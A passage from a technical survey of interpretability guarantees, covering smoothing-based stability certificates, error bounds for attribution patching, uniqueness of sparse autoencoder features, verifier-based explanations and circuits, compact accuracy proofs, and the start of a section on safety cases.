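Another problem is that the theorem uses the same γ before and after smoothing. Suppose a classifier adds up one number per visible feature and predicts from the sign of the total. Smoothing multiplies every total by λ, which shrinks γ, the distance to the decision boundary, but changes no signs, so the stability rate stays the same. The experiments are therefore a better reason than the theorem to expect smoothing to improve stability.

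### Random additions and chosen ones

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial" and may not be enough where the stakes are high. In their image tests, an explanation shows 49 of 196 patches and hides 147. Suppose that adding one of the hidden patches always changes the label, so anyone who knows which patch it is can change the label every time. At a radius of 2 there are 10,879 possible additions, and only 147 of them include that patch. The stability rate is therefore 98.6 per cent, and 150 random draws would miss the patch 13 per cent of the time.

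Larger radii bring a different problem. Sets of about half the 147 patches far outnumber much smaller or larger ones, so the rate at a radius of 100 mostly describes additions of 60 to 90 patches and hardly ever tests one of 5 or 100. Measuring the rate separately for each size and reporting the lowest, an alternative Jin and colleagues mention, avoids this.

In their attacks on saliency maps, Dombrowski and colleagues needed thousands of directed steps to find their altered images. Random noise of the same strength would be very unlikely to produce the saliency map of a cat. A guarantee about random changes therefore helps with ordinary variation, such as a slightly different crop of an X-ray, but offers little protection against someone who wants to mislead the user.

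For very small radii, a user can get the stronger guarantee without any smoothing. Running the original network on all 10,879 additions of up to two patches shows whether any of them changes the label. Two is also the largest radius that multiplicative smoothing can certify at λ = 1/4. Checking a radius of 3 takes about 530,000 runs, and a radius of 10 takes about a quadrillion.

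## Linear estimates and feature recovery inside the network

The computation needed to run a network many times also limits research on its internal components. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on a contrasting prompt, then measures how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for each component on each prompt. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, uses slopes to estimate the effects of all the components from a single backward pass.

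### The estimate and its remainder

Let a be a component's activation on the first prompt, a + δ its activation on the other, and M the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two answers' logits. The true effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching estimates it as the slope of M at a times δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

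error = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ), where |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / 6.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at a, so the first term measures how strongly the response curves in the direction of the patch. The constant L₃ limits how fast this curvature can change between a and a + δ. The bound assumes that M has continuous second derivatives near the line between these two points. Smooth activation functions and softmax satisfy this assumption, and so do normalisation layers unless all their inputs are equal. ReLU networks violate it because they have kinks.

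The assumption covers only one short line, so it is much weaker than a limit on the whole network. But nobody knows L₃ exactly. Zhang and Wang estimated it by measuring the curvature at three points on the line. The resulting bound held for 82 per cent of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. A true bound would always hold, so in the other cases the three points must have missed the sharpest change in curvature.

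Good estimates for single components do not guarantee a good estimate for a circuit. In the four-input network G, the slopes at the full input exactly predict the effect of removing any single feature. But because the features interact, adding up these estimates gives a loss of 0 for removing features 1 and 2 together, when the true loss is 1, and a loss of 4 for removing features 3 and 4, when the true loss is 2.

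### Where a straight line misleads

An attention head converts scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a position's score is 5 below that of the only other position, which gives it a weight of 0.007. A patch that raises the score by 10 increases the weight to 0.993, a rise of 0.99. The linear estimate of the rise is only 0.07, because the weight barely responds to small changes in the score at the starting point. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identified this form of saturation and proposed recomputing the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the network.

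Saturation matters more for some patches than for others. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that swapping a model's whole internal state kept 90 per cent of its effect even with the attention weights frozen. Patches along a learned direction can push the scores much further.

Effects that cancel are another source of error. If a component raises the output by 1 along one route and lowers it by 0.9 along another, its true effect is 0.1. If the estimate for the first route is 10 per cent too low, the estimated total is 0, and a search based on such estimates would discard the component.

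Normalisation layers cause errors in the opposite direction. Suppose a component writes nothing on the first prompt, while the others together write a vector of length 1. A patch adds a second vector, of length 3 and at right angles to the first, and the layer then rescales the total to length 1. The linear estimate of the component's share is 3, but the true value is 3/√10, or about 0.95.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's response downstream of the component. The curvature of this response was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone produced errors above 750 per cent.

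### Agreement with real interventions

In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the connections between components and found an R² of only 0.27. Because the fitted line had a slope of 0.53, they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. However, the slope of a least-squares line is the correlation (here 0.52) times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the standard deviations must have been almost equal. The weak correlation alone therefore explains the slope.

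Zhang and Wang tested newer models on three tasks: working out which of two people receives something (names), completing a year with a larger number (years) and recalling facts. The errors below are averaged over the five components with the largest real effects and given as a percentage of the range of real effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature term | Curvature term, five steps |
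|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4% | 0.6% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Adding the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ takes one more backward pass. It usually improves the linear estimate but overshoots when the patch is large, as in Pythia-410M on names. Splitting the patch into five steps divides the bound on the remaining error by 25.

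For facts, integrated gradients with ten steps had errors of 40.6 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and 63.9 per cent for Pythia-410M, almost the same as the five-step correction. This is puzzling because, by the completeness proof, averaging the slope along the whole line gives the true effect exactly, so more steps should remove the error. The response may have sharp turns that both methods miss, or the estimates and measurements may correspond to slightly different interventions.

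Users can check for unreliable estimates by dividing the curvature term by the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components whose error exceeded half their effect, but only 36 per cent of flagged components had such an error. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real effect on the names task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The check flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

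Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use a different remedy that requires no smoothness in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They actually patch a random sample of components, then shift all the other estimates by the median error in the sample. This works because errors on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same amount of computation to check the largest estimates.

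Errors also recur across prompts. For average effects on factual recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent. The theorems behind the method rely on random sampling, which the researcher controls, but the size of the improvement depends on how consistent the errors are from prompt to prompt.

### Adding up what attention heads write

Li and colleagues, who searched Pythia-410M for the heads behind the count effect, use a simpler linear estimate. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum from which the model computes its logits. A head's attribution sᵢ is what its output would contribute to the difference between the two answer logits if that output were converted directly to logits. For a set of heads, F is the total change in these attributions between the two symbol counts, and N is how much ablating the set reduces the count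 effect.

Their Theorem 4.2 bounds the gap between F and N. They define a residual ξ by the equation

output after ablation = original output − Σ sᵢ + ξ.

Taking the difference between the two counts gives N = F − (change in ξ). If the change in ξ is at most ε, then N and F differ by at most ε. A similar residual gives the same bound for patching.

The equation is true of any network, because ξ absorbs whatever the attributions leave out, so the theorem is informative only if ε is small. Li and colleagues state that a small residual is "an additional condition, not a consequence of residual-stream additivity". Deleting a head removes exactly its term from the sum, but later layers read the stream, so their outputs change too, and the final normalisation rescales the total. If a head contributes 1 and later heads make up 0.7 of it when it is missing, ablation lowers the output by only 0.3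 and the residual is 0.7.

Over 500 sets of heads for each arrangement of the symbols, the correlation between F and real interventions was 0.84 to 0.92 for ablation and 0.76 to 0.88 for patching. These figures do not bound the error, since the correlation would be 1 even if F were always twice N.

Selecting heads by attribution alone gave mixed results. With all the Cs first, the twelve heads with the largest attributions removed 70 per cent of the count effect, slightly more than the 66 per cent for the heads from the greedy search. But they scored lower for reproducing the effect by patching, at 0.65 against 0.76 for the greedy set. A researcher can measure ε for any one set by running the intervention, but then no longer needs the linear estimate for that set.

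### When a dictionary of features is unique

Heads and neurons may be the wrong units to study, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites each activation vector x as

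x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + b,

where the directions dᵢ form a dictionary shared by all inputs and only a few of the coefficients zᵢ are non-zero. The common TopK version keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few directions, which does not always identify the true features. If "terrible" and "refund" always appeared together with equal strength, one direction for the pair would reconstruct the activations just as well as two separate directions.

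Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that the features are unique under certain conditions. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of features with non-negative coefficients, or X = HV in matrix form. The rows of X are the activation vectors, the rows of V are the n features, and H holds the coefficients. Each row of H has length 1, and the features have comparable lengths. The theorem also requires:

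- sparsity: no activation vector contains more than s features, where s stays fixed as n grows
- non-degeneracy: a feature's average coefficient, where the feature is present, does not shrink towards 0 as n grows
- low co-occurrence: for every pair of features, the share of vectors with the first that also contain the second is far below 1/√n
- incoherence: the cosine between any two features approaches 0 as n grows.

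There is then a set of features that every other decomposition meeting the conditions must reproduce, though it may reorder or rescale them or split one into several. Any remaining difference in direction vanishes as n grows. The proof builds an approximate inverse of H. Roughly, the average of all the vectors that contain a given feature points almost exactly along that feature, because each other feature is in only a few of them.

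Low co-occurrence is a hard condition for language to meet. With 16,384 features, 1/√n is 1/128, so "refund" must be present in far fewer than one in 128 of the activations that contain "terrible". The condition fails completely if one concept implies another. For example, a network with one feature for dogs and another for animals would activate the animal feature every time it activated the dog feature.

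### Unique features that training does not find

Even if the data determine the features, an SAE may not learn them. Chen, Sheen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training algorithm recovers every feature, but they further assume that the features are random Gaussian vectors that occur about equally often and that the SAE's neurons learn independently of one another. If each activation contains three equally strong features and each neuron responds to 1 per cent of inputs, the theorem requires about a million neurons per feature. Their simulations succeeded with a few neurons per feature. Recovery fell sharply when co-occurrence approached 1/√n, as their theory predicts.

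*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four standard kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In one version, each feature was present 0.6 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so co-occurrence was about a third of 1/√n (1.8 per cent for n = 3,200). The TopK kind recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, but the other three recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

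In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, and the most common ones broke the co-occurrence limit. All four kinds explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

Other recovery theorems also need strong sparsity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where an activation almost never contains more than one feature, and finds that features can otherwise shrink or vanish. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyzes data that does not come from sparse features, but it describes the best dictionary without guaranteeing that it is the true one.

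### Checking the conditions on real networks

Nobody can observe a real network's true features, so researchers cannot check these conditions directly. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that sparsity and incoherence hold, but measured them on the SAE's own dictionary. Random directions would pass the incoherence test too, since the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations.

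Evidence also suggests that some features are not single directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a counting task in which a model represents a quantity along a curve. An SAE splits this curve into pieces and represents it with several directions. No theorem about sums of fixed directions determines where the SAE should split the curve.

X = HV also requires exact reconstruction of the activations, which the learned dictionaries do not achieve. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) reports a squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1 for a standard TopK dictionary on Pythia-160M. The unexplained part may be noise, or it may contain features that the dictionary lacks.

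Nelson and colleagues ask when two training runs must agree, rather than whether they find the true features. Two SAEs can share a dictionary and still describe the same activation differently. If the dictionary contains the directions right, up and diagonal, for example, the point (1, 1) is both right plus up and a multiple of the diagonal. They prove that two SAEs nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of the directions, if each reconstructs almost every activation well, uses sufficiently varied combinations of directions, and keeps the directions active in any two observed activations nearly at right angles to one another. The disagreement vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to 0.

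These conditions are easier to check, but results on real networks do not yet match the theorem's prediction. With an improved encoder, two runs on artificial data agreed almost perfectly on which directions were active (an overlap of 0.997 out of 1). On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four tested (0.148) but also the lowest overlap (0.375). Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the training process. The error may also be too far from 0 for the theorem to imply agreement.

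Other studies confirm that dictionaries depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that when SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features were shared between seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 directions each on GPT-2. On average, a direction reappeared in 75 per cent of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

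The unstable directions from one run span nearly the same subspace as those from another, much as two different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. The network therefore has structure there, but the individual directions, and any labels a researcher gives them, depend partly on the random seed. Deleting the unstable directions did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than deleting the stable ones.

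### Dictionaries from networks that learned nothing

To judge a dictionary without knowing the true features, researchers often ask a language model to describe what activates each direction, then test how well the description predicts new activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models with random weights. The scores were close to those for trained models in many settings, particularly in the larger models.

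Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network passes on. The scores fell to near chance when they replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise each time the word appeared. A description can therefore be accurate without referring to anything the network learned. The trained models did differ clearly from the random ones in later layers, where their directions responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few.

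Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts inside the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. One baseline let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine of at least 0.8). With 73,728 directions to choose from, the nearest one could reach a cosine of roughly 0.67 with any given feature, so this baseline could learn a good deal. Its success therefore does not show that trained directions are meaningless, although a high score on these tests does not show that an SAE has found the true features.

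### Useful without being true

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of this. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a network uses. The stable directions support this view because they carry most of the information that matters for prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from directions that recur across seeds, and these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

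On this view, recovery theorems matter less than experiments. If a direction seems to represent watermarks, a hospital can remove it from the activations, see whether the diagnosis changes, and compare the result with removing a random direction. This test works even if the dictionary is only one of many possible ones. But if no direction in the dictionary represents watermarks, the hospital cannot conclude that the network ignores them. Information about watermarks could be spread over several directions or lie in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

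## Verified explanations, verified circuits and compact proofs

Deleting a direction and rerunning the network tests one input at a time. A neural network verifier is a program that proves statements about every input in a region, such as all X-rays whose pixels each differ from those of a given X-ray by at most 0.01. It works with the network's weights, so the proof needs no assumption about diminishing returns, small slopes or sparsity.

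### Features that guarantee a prediction

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses verifiers to find sufficient explanations. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their input values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take within a stated region.

In this example, a program flags a review as a complaint whenever the four-input network G exceeds 0.5. Within the region, each feature that is not fixed can take any value from 0 to 1. Fixing feature 1 at 1 is sufficient, because the first half of G then stays at 1 and the second half is never negative. Fixing features 3 and 4 is also sufficient. So "terrible" guarantees the flag on its own, as do "not" and "good" together.

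The simplest verifiers prove such claims by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With feature 1 fixed at 1, the input to the first ReLU, 1 − x1 − x2, lies between −1 and 0, so its output is 0 and the first half of G is exactly 1. The input to the second ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second half of G is twice that output, so it lies between 0 and 2. Adding the two halves puts the output of G between 1 and 3, which is always above 0.5.

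Ranges can also be too wide to prove a true claim. The formula x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) computes the smaller of two features, and here that value lies between 0 and 1. Range arithmetic gives −1 to 1, because it treats the two appearances of x1 as if they could have different values. An exact verifier avoids this by checking each ReLU's two cases (zero or positive) separately, but the number of combinations can double with every ReLU. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a region contains an input that changes the prediction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

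### Dropping features one at a time

The search starts with the set of all features, which is always sufficient. It removes one feature at a time, uses the verifier to check whether the rest are still sufficient, and puts the feature back if they are not. One pass through the features gives a minimal set, meaning that no remaining feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. A second pass is unnecessary because fixing more features never breaks the guarantee, so a feature that was needed in a larger set is still needed in the smaller set left at the end.

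A minimal set is not always the smallest. If the search goes through G's features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it ends with features 3 and 4, but in the reverse order it ends with feature 1 alone. A program also can't test all the features separately and drop every one that passes, because each of G's four features can be dropped if the other three stay fixed, but the output can fall to 0 if all four are free.

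The region also affects the size of the explanation. If the network gives the same answer everywhere in the region, the empty set is sufficient, and the search returns no features. A robust network can therefore have an empty explanation for a small region and a long one for a larger region.

Because each feature needs its own query, Bassan and colleagues speed up the queries by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs ranges that always contain the original network's outputs, so a set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is provably sufficient for the original. Ordinary surrogates don't come with this guarantee. If the ranges are too wide, the explanation includes unnecessary features, and the program repeats the search on a somewhat larger network.

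*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features in one step. Its verifier finds a linear upper bound on how far a rival class's logit could exceed the predicted class's. Suppose the rival's logit is at least 3 lower when every feature is fixed, and freeing each of four features could narrow the gap by at most 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 2. The first three add up to 2.7, which is less than 3, so the program can free them together. If the bound is so loose that it allows the rival to be ahead even with every feature fixed, the program can't free any features.

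Boumazouza and colleagues used this method to produce the first formal explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They report that exact methods cannot handle such a network. The sets of input features in these explanations provably suffice for the prediction, but a tighter verifier might shrink them further.

### The smallest explanation is harder to find

Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient set of features is NP-hard even for a decision tree. For neural networks it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still, because an algorithm has to search over sets of features and, for each set, over inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) extends this kind of hardness proof to sufficiency within a limited region around the input.

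Settling for a nearly smallest set does not help in the worst case. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study a weaker requirement, that the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability when features outside the set take random values from a dataset. They prove that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a bounded approximation to the smallest such set for a neural network, even if the dataset contains a single example. Since the full set of n features always qualifies, the bound must be one that does not grow with n.

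The difficulty comes from explaining one prediction at a time. Bassan, Huang and Katz call the probability for one input "local" and its average over all inputs "global", and only the global version has a useful structure. For example, suppose a bank refuses loans only to people who have debts and no income, and all four combinations of debt and income are equally common. One applicant has both debts and an income, so the bank approves the loan.

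| Features fixed | Chance that this applicant's result stays the same | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Debt | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Income | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Fixing the debt lowers the local probability from 0.75 to 0.5, so the local function is not monotone. The global function measures how often two random people who match on the fixed features get the same result. It is monotone for every network and every distribution of inputs, because fixing one more feature splits each group of matching people into subgroups, and agreement within the subgroups is on average at least as high as in the whole group.

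If the features are independent, the global function is also supermodular, meaning that the gain from fixing a feature never shrinks as the set of fixed features grows. In the table, fixing the debt adds 0.125 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second. This happens because the average agreement is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each subset of the fixed features, and a feature adds more of these terms when it joins a larger set.

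A contrastive explanation instead identifies features that are likely to change the prediction if they change. Its global function equals 1 minus the global sufficiency of the features left unchanged. For independent features, this function is therefore submodular, meaning that the gain from adding a feature shrinks as the set grows, as the greedy search theorem requires. A related theorem about reaching a target value then limits the size of the set that greedy search returns to the order of ln |D| times the smallest possible size, where |D| is the number of examples.

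For sufficient sets, the guarantee includes an extra factor that depends on how much the gains grow. The printed formula divides a feature's gain when added last by its gain when added first, which would make this factor at most 1. The usual definition for growing gains inverts the fraction, and the factor then has no upper limit. For example, if a network outputs the exclusive-or of two features, neither feature helps alone, so greedy search may add any number of irrelevant features before it finds the pair.

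The independence assumption fails for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Monotonicity doesn't depend on that assumption, so given a fixed dataset, a program can still find a minimal global set for any network by dropping features. But a global set describes which features matter across many patients, while a doctor usually wants to know which ones matter for a single patient.

### Circuits that agree with the model throughout a region

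Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same idea to circuits. A circuit is usually judged by whether it reproduces the model's output on a sample of inputs while fixed values replace all the other components. They define two stronger requirements:

- Input robustness: for every input in a continuous region, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's.
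- Patching robustness: on each chosen input, the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's whatever values the other components take, provided that some input in a region could produce them.

A standard verifier handles one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the model runs on a second input and supplies the values of the components outside the circuit.

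Their algorithm removes components one at a time, like the search for sufficient features, but here one pass may not give a minimal circuit. In their example, a model outputs x2 by combining several components with exclusive-or. A circuit with the components x2, x1 and x1 is correct because the two copies of x1 cancel. Removing any one component makes it incorrect, but removing both copies of x1 together leaves a correct circuit containing only x2.

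This cannot happen if adding components never breaks a faithful circuit, a property that Hadad and colleagues connect to the two kinds of robustness. When a component joins the circuit, its computed value replaces its patched value. If the circuit already agrees with the model under every possible patch, it still agrees after this replacement. They prove that one pass then gives a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. The theorem requires the circuit to have both kinds of robustness at once, with a patching region that includes the input region.

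It also requires that any mixture of component values from different inputs could come from a single input. Real networks can easily violate this. For example, two neurons that compute the same thing always have equal values, so no input makes one high and the other low. A verifier can include such mixtures by letting each component vary independently, but the circuit must then withstand combinations the model never produces.

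Another algorithm gives a lower limit on circuit size. It looks for small groups of components whose joint removal breaks the model. If removing A breaks it, removing B breaks it, and removing C and D together breaks it, then every faithful circuit contains A, B and at least one of C and D, so it has at least three components. In some runs, the size of the circuit found by the one-pass search matched this limit, which proves that no smaller one exists.

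Hadad and colleagues tested the method on small image networks, with 100 circuits per dataset and regions of the size that verification competitions use. The components were neurons for handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Components, sampled search | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Components, verified search | Time per verified circuit |
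|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second. All the verified circuits hold throughout the region by design, since the algorithm rejects any that fail. The sampled circuits often failed, but fixing them took few extra components. For patching, between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or average values met the stronger requirement. Verified circuits of about the same size took between 3 and 90 minutes each.

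### Certificates for parts of language models

Researchers have also applied verifiers to parts of small language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prove that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when the embeddings change slightly. They tested two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier research had labelled as detectors of repeated words. For embedding changes within a radius of 0.0005, they certified one head on all 60 prompts and the other on only one. At a radius of 0.002, they certified neither head on any prompt.

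In deeper layers, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation, estimates the largest error of that approximation from samples, and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor of up to 2. Attacks on 450 cases found no false certificate. But a sample can miss the worst error, so these results are strong tests rather than complete proofs. A bound that needs no sampling is much looser. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1 per cent of cases in about 45 minutes per input. Attacks failed in 90.9 per cent of cases, so the true share could be more than twice the certified share.

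In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations across a region. They obtained error bounds for every layer of GPT-2, and their method also runs on the autoencoders of Llama 3.2 1B. The error bounds were larger in later layers. They also found larger errors there using attacks, so loose bounds are not the only cause.

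Using the verifier while training an autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer cut the proved error by about 90 per cent. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features stay among the strongest throughout the region. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2, whose predicted next word changed in 21 per cent of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym. They warn that an accurate autoencoder can still lack a feature that matters, as in the hospital's search for watermarks.

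Each of these results covers a single layer. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's region from sampled activations and have not proved that the outputs of earlier layers always stay inside it. A proof for the whole model would have to link the regions, and their region at layer 6 was about five times too small for that.

### Turning an understanding into a shorter proof

A guarantee for a region around one input doesn't cover most of what a network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs. For a small enough task, running the network on every input is enough to prove such a bound. Their idea is that someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove a good bound with less computation.

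"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each model has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

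The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model is correct on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also correct on the sequences that mix them. The program therefore needs to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by replacing the attention scores with a single direction that represents the size of a number.

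| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking all such combinations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores as far as possible | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst possible value, which loosens the bound. The lower bounds further down therefore don't mean that the models are less accurate.

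Small unexplained errors can add up quickly under this rule. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't establish the signs must allow for a total of 1. In the trained models, the main direction in the attention scores was about 620 times stronger than the next, so one direction describes the scores well. But the scores are a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

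A proof can also expose a wrong explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 small networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Their proof has three steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. Because of its symmetry, one run shows by how much the correct answer leads on every input.
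2. Bound how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones.
3. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must be correct on all of them.

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a guarantee do not work as the explanation describes. An older explanation of the same task gave a bound of 0 for every network. Intervention experiments had seemed to support the older explanation, but they gave similar results on a network that it could not describe.

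A loose bound is weaker evidence than a tight one, because the looseness may come from the proof rather than the explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

In both studies, researchers had to design the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder whose features describe many layers at once. The proof bounds the error at each layer by

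error at layer l ≤ K · (error at layer l − 1) + new error,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 already allows for an error of 590 at the end. For language models that write children's stories, the method gives useful bounds for single layers but only a vacuous one for the whole model.

Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The study therefore trained crosscoders in which one feature dominates each neuron. Keeping only each neuron's dominant feature preserved about 60 per cent of a layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the proof's simplification more accurate, but the whole-model bound is still vacuous.

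### What the verifier takes as given

Someone has to choose the region. For text, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so their certificates at these radii do not cover any change of wording. Ladner and Althoff use regions that contain the embeddings of synonyms, which comes closer to what users care about but makes strong guarantees harder to prove. For the hospital, a region of faint pixel noise would not include an X-ray from another scanner or one without the watermark.

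The verifier also proves only the property it is given. A sufficient explanation guarantees that the prediction stays the same, even if the prediction is wrong, so the watermark is a valid sufficient explanation if it guarantees a prediction of disease. Similarly, a circuit can stay within its tolerance and still disagree with the model. If the model's two leading logits are 5.0 and 4.6, a circuit whose logits are each within 0.5 of the model's can choose the other class. Accuracy bounds need an exact rule for the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for diagnosing pneumonia.

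Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, while computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from the verifier, and many deployed models use fewer bits. Wu and colleagues leave rounding errors out of their proof, while Gross and colleagues treat them separately. If a proof shows that the correct class leads by 0.1, and rounding can change that lead by at most 0.001, the result also holds for the deployed network. However, someone has to prove that limit for the hardware and number format in use.

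## Which guarantees could support a safety case

A safety case connects what has been proved about a network to a decision such as whether a hospital should use it. Even a proof that allows for rounding establishes only one statement about the network, so it cannot settle that decision alone.

### Claims, arguments and doubts

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this classifier is acceptably safe for flagging pneumonia at this hospital, where a radiologist also reads every X-ray". An argument breaks this claim into sub-claims, and those into smaller ones, until a test result, a proof or a record can support each one.

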